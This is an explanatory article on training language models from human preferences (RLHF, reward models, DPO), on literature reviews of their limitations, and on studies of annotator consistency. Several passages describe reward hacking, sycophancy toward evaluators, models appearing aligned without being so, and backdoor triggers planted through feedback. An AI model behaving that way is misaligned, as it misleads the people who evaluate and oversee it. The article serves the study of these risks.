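# Limitations and risks of aligning AI systems to human preferences

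## How AI systems are trained on human preferences

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Developers commonly align large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by training them on human preferences. People compare a model's answers, and the developer then trains the model to write more answers like the ones they preferred. The best-known version of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which played a large part in turning programs that continue a text into assistants that follow instructions. Most of its limitations trace back to a particular step of the procedure.

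A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) points out that this is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody knows how to write down what makes an answer good so that a model can be trained for it directly. The usual reason for asking people to judge examples instead, given in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026), is that people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can define it. Researchers first tried this approach on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, before OpenAI applied it to all kinds of instructions.

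### The procedure step by step

The usual example is InstructGPT, the name Ouyang and colleagues gave to OpenAI's models from that project. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the same three stages as the standard pipeline.

The team began by hiring about 40 contractors on the strength of a screening test. These were the project's annotators, meaning people paid or recruited to rate or compare a model's answers. They wrote example answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3, OpenAI's text predictor of the time, to imitate them on a set of about 13,000 prompts. The result is what "base model" will mean from here on: the model as it stands just before preference training. (Many technical reports use the phrase for the raw text predictor, one stage earlier.)

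Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the method yields a lot of data for each prompt an annotator reads. The team used these records, known as preference data, to train a reward model, which is a second language model altered to output a single number for each answer. The number is higher for answers that annotators would probably prefer.

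The last stage used about 31,000 further prompts and no human labels. The language model wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. From each score the team subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's word-by-word probabilities drifted from those of the base model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty matters because the reward model is only accurate on answers resembling those it learned from, and because without some restraint the language model can end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

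In 85% of comparisons, annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But any two annotators agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of these judgements would have been different with another annotator.

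*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production training as a cycle in which developers keep collecting preferences and updating the reward model. The people who supply the comparisons therefore influence a model repeatedly, and after the first round they judge answers that their earlier judgements helped to shape.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators report choices, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from the 1950s about how scores relate to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

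P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose response A has a reward score of 1.405 and response B has a score of 1. The gap is 0.405, exp(−0.405) is about 0.667, and the chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.667), or 60%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the chance because it depends only on the gap, so a reward score has no meaning on its own.

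To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. If 60 out of 100 annotators picked A, and nothing else constrained the two scores, the fit would settle on a gap of 0.405 between them. In practice, the same parameters have to score every answer to every prompt, so the score of one answer also depends on what annotators thought of quite different ones. Sharing parameters also allows the reward model to score answers nobody has judged.

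A choice between two answers doesn't record how strongly the person preferred one. Sixty per cent for A could come from a hundred people who each find A marginally better, or from sixty who strongly favour it and forty who strongly object, and the fitted gap between the answers is the same in both cases. How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to recover. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, analysed HelpSteer3, a public dataset that contains choices, scores and written comments. Choices alone captured most of the information needed to recover the annotators' overall preference between two answers, and the scores and comments added only a little. This is reassuring about the direction of a group's preference, but it doesn't help much when sixty people strongly favour an answer and forty strongly object, because one overall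 preference has to represent both groups.

Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they score. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the reward model goes through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks the pair. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which such generative reward models handled unfamiliar answers better than traditional Bradley–Terry models. This changes the scoring method more than the source of the standard, since the developers trained the reward model to match recorded preference rankings and helpfulness scores, many of them from human annotators.

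### From scores to a changed model

In the final stage the developer wants high scores but also wants the model to stay near its starting point. The standard way to write down this compromise is to maximise

average score − (1/β) × KL(trained model, base model).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The optimisation strength, β, sets how far training may move the model from the base model towards high-scoring answers. A large β weakens the penalty, so the model can move further.

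This problem has an exact solution, at least for an ideal model that can assign any probability to any answer. Imagine shifting a sliver of probability from answer B to answer A. The gain is the score gap, r(A) − r(B). The cost is 1/β times the difference between how far A has already risen, relative to the base model, and how far B has, both on a logarithmic scale. At the optimum the gain and the cost balance for every pair of answers, which gives

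new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training, on this idealised account, takes the answers the base model would have given anyway and reweights them exponentially by score.

The exponential can turn a mild preference among annotators into something close to a rule. If the base model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 0.405, as before, the trained model gives the better-scored answer 60% of the time at β = 1, which matches the annotators' split. That share rises to 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. The result also depends on the base model. If it gave the better-scored answer only 10% of the time, β = 5 would raise that to 46%, and an answer with a base probability of zero would stay at zero however high its score.

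Real training only approximates the formula. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) notes that algorithms such as PPO approach it when run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model, but a developer may well stop sooner. The formula is still the best simple guide to the direction in which training pushes a model.

### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

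A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N, the language model draws N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With the two equally common answers above, best-of-4 returns the higher-scoring one 94% of the time, since it fails only when all four draws miss that answer. The rate is the same whether the gap between the scores is 0.405 or 0.001, because only their order matters. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N is also a reweighting of the base model, this time an exact one, with N in place of β.

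Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It rearranges the reweighting formula so that an answer's reward equals 1/β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its base probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. This shared term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards. The resulting formula expresses the probability of people's choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and the developer can fit it directly to the comparisons as an ordinary classification problem. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

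DPO removes the reward model but keeps the faults that come from the preference data. It aims at the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a reward model, under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) treats the two methods as equivalent in its analysis. The practical difference is that DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed collection of comparisons, while reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, uses reinforcement learning for this reason.

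### Two quantities that share a symbol

People vary in how reliably they pick the answer that they value more. Write u(A) and u(B) for what two answers are really worth to someone, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

P(this person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−η × (u(A) − u(B)))),

where η is choice sharpness. If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5, a person with η = 4 picks A about 60% of the time and a person with η = 22 picks it about 90% of the time. At η = 0 the choice is a coin toss.

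So η describes people, while β is a decision the developer makes about training. They are easy to confuse because they multiply. A reward model fitted to a single person recovers η × u, up to a constant, and training then reweights answers by exp(β × η × u), so a sharper chooser and a stronger optimiser push the model in the same way. Worse, the literature often uses β for η, or for the inverse of β. From here on, β always means optimisation strength and η always means choice sharpness, which is how Halpern and colleagues use the two letters. Formulas from other papers need translating:

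| Work | Symbol in the work | What it stands for | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and colleagues | β and η | optimisation strength and choice sharpness | β and η |
| Shapira and colleagues | β | optimisation strength | β |
| Gölz and colleagues | β | choice sharpness | η |
| Gölz and colleagues | τ | upper limit on the KL divergence from the base model | none; a larger τ acts like a larger β |
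| Rafailov and colleagues | β | weight of the penalty for drifting | 1/β |
| Ouyang and colleagues | β | weight of the penalty for drifting | 1/β |

A β of 0.1 in the DPO paper is therefore a β of 10 here. Gölz and colleagues prove that a loss grows with β, where β measures how consistently people choose the option they prefer, not how hard the model was trained.

### What preference data still does in 2026

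Developers now train models on other signals as well as human comparisons. In mathematics and programming, they can use verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer against a known solution or runs the code. If every prompt allows such a check, they may not need preference data at all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers skipped RLHF to avoid the noise of a reward model. Conversation and advice rarely allow such checks, so developers still use preferences there. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA trained mainly on verifiable rewards and then added a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction following and the quality of interaction. For its successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA combined both kinds of reward in one stage and also trained an "alignment teacher", mostly by RLHF and partly on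 newly collected preference data. When NVIDIA merged its specialist models into one, that teacher guided training on 20% of the prompts in the first round and 30% in the second. Developers can also use AI-written feedback for some of the tasks that programs cannot check. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) recommends rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging an answer, for qualities such as safety or how well an answer explains something. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that results then depend heavily on the quality of the grader, typically another language model. *Rufus-Air* collected no new human labels and used an existing open reward model. Anthropic aims its later training at the values in a written constitution but still engages paid workers for "preference selection", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable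 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Developers thus use preference data mostly where no program can check the answer, which is also where errors in that data are hardest to catch.

### Where the procedure can fail

Errors can arise in what people report, in how their reports are combined, and in how training uses the result. An annotator may pick a flattering answer or have no settled view, but the reward model is fitted to the choice either way. When annotators disagree, the reward model still gives each answer a single score. Under ideal conditions, these scores rank answers by their Borda score, the probability that people prefer an answer to another drawn at random from the candidates. A reward model that is nearly right on average can still be badly wrong about the few answers it scores highest, and a large β makes those answers the most common.

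## What reviews of the research name as limitations

By 2023 researchers had reported so many faults in preference training that several groups set out to collect them. Three of the resulting reviews list overlapping faults, even though the teams gathered their material in very different ways. The reviews are now partly out of date. The leading models at the time were GPT-4 and the first versions of Claude, and one team ended its literature search less than three months after ChatGPT appeared.

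### How the authors built their lists

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes 23 problems with RLHF. Ten arise in collecting human feedback, five in the reward model and six in the resulting language model. The other two come from training the reward model and the language model together.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" calls a problem tractable if better methods could deal with it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. Mistakes by tired or rushed annotators are a tractable problem, while people's inability to judge answers to questions that are too hard for them is a fundamental one. Ten of the 23 problems are fundamental, including four of the five in the reward model. The paper acknowledges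 that the distinction is soft. It also doesn't indicate severity, since a hostile annotator planting a hidden trigger in the model counts as a tractable problem even though a successful attack could do a lot of damage.

Casper and colleagues count among the fundamental problems that easily collected forms of feedback carry little information. In their example, an evaluator always values answers of type A at 1. The evaluator values answers of type B at 10 in 40% of cases, but at zero in the other 60%, after overlooking what is good about them. A therefore wins 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model would score it 0.405 higher than B. Yet B is worth 4 on average, even with the overlooked answers counted as zero, while A is worth 1. Casper and colleagues conclude that training on comparisons favours answers with a good median value over answers with a good average value.

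Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed a fixed set of papers using the same questions for each. They searched titles in a computational linguistics archive and on a preprint server, which gave them 175 papers after removing duplicates. They kept 57 and added 38 from the reference lists, for a total of 95. Two authors screened the same 70 papers and agreed on 82% of the inclusion decisions. The review centers on the 50 papers that used human feedback to train large language models.

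From these they drew five unresolved challenges:

- People do not share one set of preferences and values.
- Researchers define "preferences" and "values" inconsistently, and often treat them as the same thing.
- Feedback covers only a small part of the situations a model will meet.
- It is hard to turn a word like "good" into instructions that different annotators will apply in the same way.
- The people who supply the ratings are too few and too unlike the wider population.

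The review groups these challenges inconsistently, with two counted as conceptual in its introduction and three in its later discussion. It is strongest in its counts of research practices. Most of the 50 papers relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate a model, and only nine documented their annotators well, for instance with a demographic breakdown.

The largest of the three reviews, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), is also the least specific to preference training. "Bidirectional" means that it covers how people adapt to AI as well as how developers adapt AI to people, so many of its papers concern explanations, tutoring or the workplace. The team followed PRISMA, a set of reporting rules for systematic reviews, and narrowed 34,213 publications to 411, mostly from January 2019 to January 2024. Thirteen researchers coded the 411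 papers.

An AI system could aim at people's preferences, or at their instructions, intentions, informed desires, interests or values. Shen and colleagues, drawing on earlier philosophical work, list three objections to aiming at preferences. People want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how other people should behave, and it isn't obvious that an AI system should satisfy those. And people adjust their wants to their circumstances, so someone who has learned to expect little may ask for less than they deserve.

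### Which risks each review names

The table compares the three reviews on six recurring risks. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model earns high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the scoring.

| Risk | Casper and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable ratings | Preferences depend on context and change over time; annotators also make careless mistakes | Preferences are unstable, sometimes contradictory, and sensitive to how researchers ask | Values and preferences change, partly because people use AI |
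| Unrepresentative annotators | Developers find it difficult to select representative people | Small and poorly documented groups supply most of the feedback | Many studies align AI with "humans" without specifying a group |
| Aggregation | One reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and the majority wins | Researchers ignore disagreement when they pool responses | Methods built on preference datasets may favour majority values |
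| Sycophancy and amplification of users' biases | Models pander to evaluators' biases; RLHF can make this worse, but its share of the blame is unclear | Not among the five challenges | Not among the listed challenges |
| Reward errors | Reward models generalise badly, and optimising an imperfect one leads to reward hacking | Models may overfit the feedback, or look aligned without being so | Easy substitutes for the real goal, such as human approval, lead to reward hacking |
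| Loss of variety | Reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less diverse | Not among the five challenges | Not among the listed challenges |

All three teams name problems with who gives feedback, how consistent it is and how developers combine it, and all three name some version of reward error. Only Casper and colleagues list sycophancy and loss of variety, probably because the teams were looking for different things. Kirk and colleagues coded the papers they reviewed for how researchers collected feedback and built it into models, while sycophancy and loss of variety appear in the model's later behavior. By 2026 sycophancy had become the subject of whole papers, including the one by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia.

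Sycophancy is hard to classify, even in the review that covers it. Casper and colleagues discuss it under biased evaluators, a problem they call tractable, and again under evaluators whom a model can mislead, a problem they call fundamental. Both classifications make sense, because a developer can recruit less biased annotators, but a model trained on approval can still benefit from winning approval it doesn't deserve.

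Entries that look alike can also rest on different facts. In the row on annotators, Casper and colleagues note that about half of OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi. Kirk and colleagues, whose 50 papers include the InstructGPT paper, describe the typical rater as a US-based English speaker with a master's degree, aged 25 to 34. Both descriptions support the verdict "unrepresentative", but different groups are missing in each, so a developer who wanted to fix the problem would have to look at the records of a particular project.

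### What a count of papers measures

A table like this shows how widely risks are reported, not how they rank in importance. Systematic reviews encourage readers to confuse the two because they often report how many papers fall under each theme. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, a review from a neighbouring field, warns against this unusually clearly. It sorts 58 sources into eight overlapping themes. The theme of safety, reliability and hallucination appears in 41 sources, and human oversight appears in four. The review treats these figures as a measure of how widely the literature reports a theme, not of how often a risk occurs or how severe it is.

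The counts that Shen and colleagues report also need careful reading. They found far more work on automatic evaluation of AI systems than on evaluation with people involved. That difference can help someone choose a research topic, but it doesn't show which kind of evaluation misses more failures. To measure how often a risk occurs, researchers need a sample of conversations and a test to apply to each one, and to judge its severity they also need to know what happened to the people affected. A review of papers doesn't provide this information. Its counts probably lean towards faults that academics can study with public data, since a harm that appears only in a company's usage logs will produce few papers however common it is.

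Three reviews don't amount to three separate confirmations, because reviews can share sources and authors. To show that annotators often disagree, for example, Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three projects: OpenAI's work on summaries, InstructGPT and an early Anthropic assistant. Kirk and colleagues cite the same three and add one from DeepMind. Micah Carroll of UC Berkeley also co-wrote both the review by Casper and colleagues and the best-known philosophical critique of preference training. The claim about annotators is still well supported, because several projects measured it, but further reviews that cite those projects don't add to the support.

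### The case against treating preferences as values

Most of the risks in the table would shrink if annotators had stable, shared preferences and reported them accurately. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even then, something important would be missing.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" opposes what it calls the preferentist approach, which it breaks into four claims. The first is that people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences, and that a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. The second is that rational agents maximise expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The third is that an AI system aligned with one person does as much as it can to satisfy that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system aligned with many people does the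 same for their combined preferences. The paper describes the approach as a cluster of views rather than a single theory, but argues that most alignment methods, including RLHF and DPO, assume at least two of the four claims.

Their first target is the usual model of human error. Researchers commonly assume that

P(choice) is proportional to exp(η × expected utility of the choice).

When there are only two answers to choose from, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write β for the quantity called η here.) The formula allows only for random mistakes, but psychologists have found that people also err in consistent directions. For example, the wording of a question sways them, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. If annotators consistently favour a confident tone, even though they wouldn't on reflection, a reward model will learn this tendency as though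 people valued the tone for itself, because a consistent tendency doesn't look like noise.

Choices alone don't contain enough information for researchers to learn people's biases and preferences at the same time. If you reverse the sign of η and of every utility in the formula, the two changes cancel and every predicted choice stays the same. The same records therefore fit both a person who usually picks what she values more and a person who wants the opposite and usually picks what she values less. Nobody believes the second description, but researchers can rule it out only by assumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann which shows that a preference for simpler explanations does not solve the problem.

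A second objection is that people cannot rank some options. A utility function gives every option a number, so any two options must be either ranked or exactly equal. But someone who asks a chatbot for help with a eulogy might receive a frank version and a kind version and be unable to say that either is better. If the two were exactly equal, fixing a clumsy phrase in the kind version would make that version the better one, yet she may well remain undecided. In that case, no pair of numbers describes her judgement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives, such as giving each answer a range of values and treating overlapping ranges as undecided. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues found that most tasks gave annotators no way to reject both answers, although some allowed ties.

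The objection with the clearest practical consequences is that preference data leave out people's reasons. If one annotator picks an answer because it is honest and another picks it because it is short, the two records are identical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build their preferences out of what philosophers call thick concepts, such as honesty, which both describe and evaluate an action, so a system that learns only the preferences misses what would tell it how to judge a new case. An example that Kirk and colleagues use to discuss incomplete feedback also illustrates this problem. A model trained to respond safely to users who deny the Holocaust may cope with the same denial in other words, but it won't necessarily learn how to respond to someone who denies that the earth is round or that vaccines work. A person who knew why the first response was right would find it easier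 to judge the other cases.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. It requires only that preferences be consistent, so a consistent preference for cruelty satisfies the theory. Combining preferences across people doesn't solve this problem, and it can conflate different kinds of judgement. For example, an annotator who marks an answer as harmful is applying a particular standard and may not be reporting what they want overall, but a developer may pool that judgement with ordinary likes and dislikes.

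The authors propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as that of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards. They present this as a research agenda. They say that their arguments are brief and that they don't claim to have settled any of the four points.

### Preferences as evidence

A defender of preference training can accept nearly all of this and still collect comparisons. The best reply is that preferences are evidence of what people value and need not be treated as the definition of it. Someone still has to ask people what the standards for a good assistant are and whether a given answer meets them. People will respond with choices, ratings or comments, which will show the same framing effects and disagreements.

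The reviews give this reply some support. Shen and colleagues prefer values to preferences as a target, but they list two unsolved problems with values: which ones to choose, and who gets to choose them. Kirk and colleagues argue that people agree on words like "helpful" and "harmless" only because nobody has defined them precisely. Two people who both endorse "harmless" may still disagree about a particular answer, and asking them to compare answers at least reveals the disagreement. Casper and colleagues criticise RLHF as it stands, but they list as an advantage that people often find judging behaviour easier than demonstrating it.

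This reply seems right as a defence of collecting preferences, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave room for reward learning in narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade one value off against another. But it doesn't justify the reinforcement learning that follows in the standard procedure. A person who weighs a preference as evidence can discount it on learning that it rested on a mistake, or on a liking for confident prose. Reinforcement learning doesn't include that step and pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, more strongly when the penalty for moving away from the base model is weaker. In practice, the developer is treating the score as the goal, whatever he or she believes about the nature of value.

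The critique also leaves open how often models go wrong because comparisons omit people's reasons, since a philosophical argument can't measure that. For many everyday requests, the omission may hardly matter. If almost everyone prefers the summary that gets the facts right, a model can learn to write accurate summaries without data on why people prefer them.

### What later work has kept

Later work repeats the complaint that alignment research leaves values undefined. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on the critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, annotates 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most of them use preferences as a stand-in for values, which they never define. Kirk and colleagues had reported a similar result from their own set of papers, although researchers who start from a critique of preferences are likely to notice this failing. *Beyond Preference-based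 Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, makes the same criticism and reports that philosophers increasingly share it.

Aggregation has grown from a single entry in the 2023 lists into a research area and is the subject of a 2026 survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues. Support for the concern that feedback carries too little information is mixed. The small gain from scores and comments in the HelpSteer3 data weakens the general case for richer feedback, but it doesn't address the example in which an evaluator undervalues the better answer 60% of the time.

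Two parts of the older reviews are out of date. Casper and colleagues described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning a language model, but developers now rely on verifiable rewards for much of that work. The 2023 reviews also assumed that the judges were people. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* observes that researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and with language models that act as judges. This means a small and unrepresentative group of annotators matters less directly, but it can still matter if the judging model learned its standards from such a group.

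A limitation called "fundamental" to RLHF can also affect the newer methods that replace it. Casper and colleagues define RLHF as including a reward model, so DPO falls outside their definition. But DPO is meant to reach the same optimum, so it has the same problem of representing a diverse society with a single reward function. Verifiable rewards avoid that problem, but only for questions that a program can check.

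## Whether annotators' ratings record stable preferences

The agreement rates that Casper and colleagues cite, between 63% and 77%, compare different annotators, so they don't measure whether one annotator would make the same choice twice. If annotators often wouldn't, a reward model learns partly from guesses and passing moods. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, looked for such reversals in two public datasets. They concluded that developers should check whether ratings reflect preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They make a good case for checking, but their figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves.

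### Agreement between people, consistency within a person

Two annotators who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, therefore advise researchers not to rely on raw percentages. The usual correction for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

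A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two annotators agree on 70% of items and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators gives a kappa of 0.46 if chance agreement is also 50%. Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other. Two annotators who each mark 90% of prompts as harmless would agree on 82% of them by chance, so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

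To measure consistency, researchers show the same person the same item again, preferably after enough other items for the person to forget the first rating. When people choose between two options, researchers can count how often they repeat their choice. On a 100-point scale, hardly anyone will give the same number twice, so researchers have to decide how large a difference counts as inconsistent.

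Agreement between annotators and the consistency of each annotator have to be measured separately. If annotators all prefer the same answer in every comparison but each picks it only 84% of the time, two of them will agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). Two perfectly reliable annotators who hold opposite views on 27% of the comparisons will also agree 73% of the time. A retest would distinguish the two groups, because the unreliable annotators would repeat their own choices only 73% of the time and the reliable ones would always repeat theirs. Collecting more choices averages out the unreliable annotators' mistakes, but with the reliable annotators it only measures a real disagreement more precisely.

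High agreement between annotators is also weak evidence that their ratings record stable preferences. Two annotators who always pick the answer on the left agree perfectly, but both reverse their choices when the answers swap places. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who focused so heavily on agreement that their coding scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Even perfect consistency over time doesn't show that annotators are measuring the same thing. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass a retest. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't detect such differences in interpretation.

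### The two datasets

Both datasets record who gave each rating, which a study of consistency needs, though neither came from a company's training process. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Participants wrote their own prompts, some deliberately about values or controversies. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider so that people could express how strongly they preferred an answer, but they acknowledge that it demands more thought than a simple choice and adds noise to each person's ratings.

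In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate 150 prompts for potential harm, from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had given each one a helpful and accurate reply. To get borderline cases, the team had a language model rewrite each of 5,692 existing prompts at 11 levels of harm, then selected 150 of the results, almost two-thirds of them from the three middle levels. The study collected 15,000 ratings, but nobody rated the same prompt twice.

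### The test and its results

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%) in PRISM and 240 out of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

They then narrowed the 136 PRISM pairs to the 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. In the most striking example, the user wrote "Hello", the model greeted the user and offered to help, and one annotator rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

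Ghafouri and colleagues interpret such cases using two traditions in the study of opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same policy questions, asked at different times, were almost uncorrelated. He concluded that these people had no opinion on the matter and had answered anyway. Such answers are called non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. For example, a patient may accept an operation with a 90% survival rate and refuse one with a 10% mortality rate. People also sometimes choose one option over another and then give the rejected option the higher score. Constructed preferences differ from non-attitudes because the person is responding to something in the question, although a different wording could bring other considerations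 to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues add measurement artefacts, which arise when someone misreads the item or misunderstands the task, and genuine preferences, which should survive a retest. They sorted the 44 cases by hand:

| Response type | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
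| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The categories are useful because each calls for a different response from the developer, but the counts are less informative. The coders classified a case as a non-attitude when they couldn't think of any plausible preference that someone might hold about it, which is typical of greetings and thanks. Because they used the type of content to decide the category, all 18 cases with such generic content were bound to be classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues nonetheless treat this match as evidence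 that the categories capture something real.

### How many of the gaps are contradictions

In 70 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt was the same but the answers differed. An annotator who rates a good answer 80 and a poor one 40 is doing what the researchers asked. Only 65 pairs had identical prompts and identical answers, including 21 in which two different models produced the same text.

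In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues add to the confusion by reporting 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to every opening prompt, so this larger pool probably includes many pairs of different answers too. That would explain why the inconsistency rate barely changes when the threshold for similar prompts changes.

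The 44 exact repeats avoid this problem, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected them because their scores were at least 15 points apart. The finding that 57% were non-attitudes therefore applies only to inconsistent ratings and doesn't measure how common they are. Forty-four large gaps would be alarming if annotators had rated 60 identical items twice, but would indicate high consistency if they had rated 4,000 twice.

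Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time. After the opening turn, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model together, and a model sometimes writes the same thing twice. In one published example, a model accepts the user's thanks and mentions its tips on investing, and the annotator gave this reply both 100 and 50. The same exchange is unlikely to have occurred word for word in two conversations, so the annotator probably saw both copies at once and may have marked one down for being a duplicate, which wouldn't show a change of mind. The greeting is better evidence, because PRISM never put three answers from one model on the same screen, so that annotator must have rated it on at least two occasions.

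The PluriHarms figure of 240 also includes many sensible ratings. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that only three of these pairs asked for the same thing in different words. They expected one prompt in each of the other four to seem more harmful, for example because it asked for more of a pupil's personal details. In 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as expected.

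After accounting for these differences, Ghafouri and colleagues count 78 of the 673 observations (11.6%) as inconsistent. In 47 of these, the annotator gave equivalent prompts scores more than 30 points apart. In the other 31, the annotator scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. This is a fairer estimate than 36%, but it still depends on one researcher's view of which prompts are equivalent and which are worse.

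That view may not hold for the pair with the most inconsistent ratings. Both prompts are requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator gave them 100 and 0. The first mentions rapidly increasing reactivity and ignoring alarms, while the second is about maximising power output. On average, annotators gave the first 80 and the second 65. If they had been rating at random, the averages should have been close. Many may have thought the first request sounded more like sabotage, and they might make the same judgement if asked again next month.

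The second pair, about looking for security flaws in an app, is a cleaner test. Its two prompts averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. Their ratings could be unstable, or some people may reliably find the first wording worse and others the second. Only a retest could distinguish between these explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which two of 15 participants (about 13%) gave noticeably different scores to reworded items.

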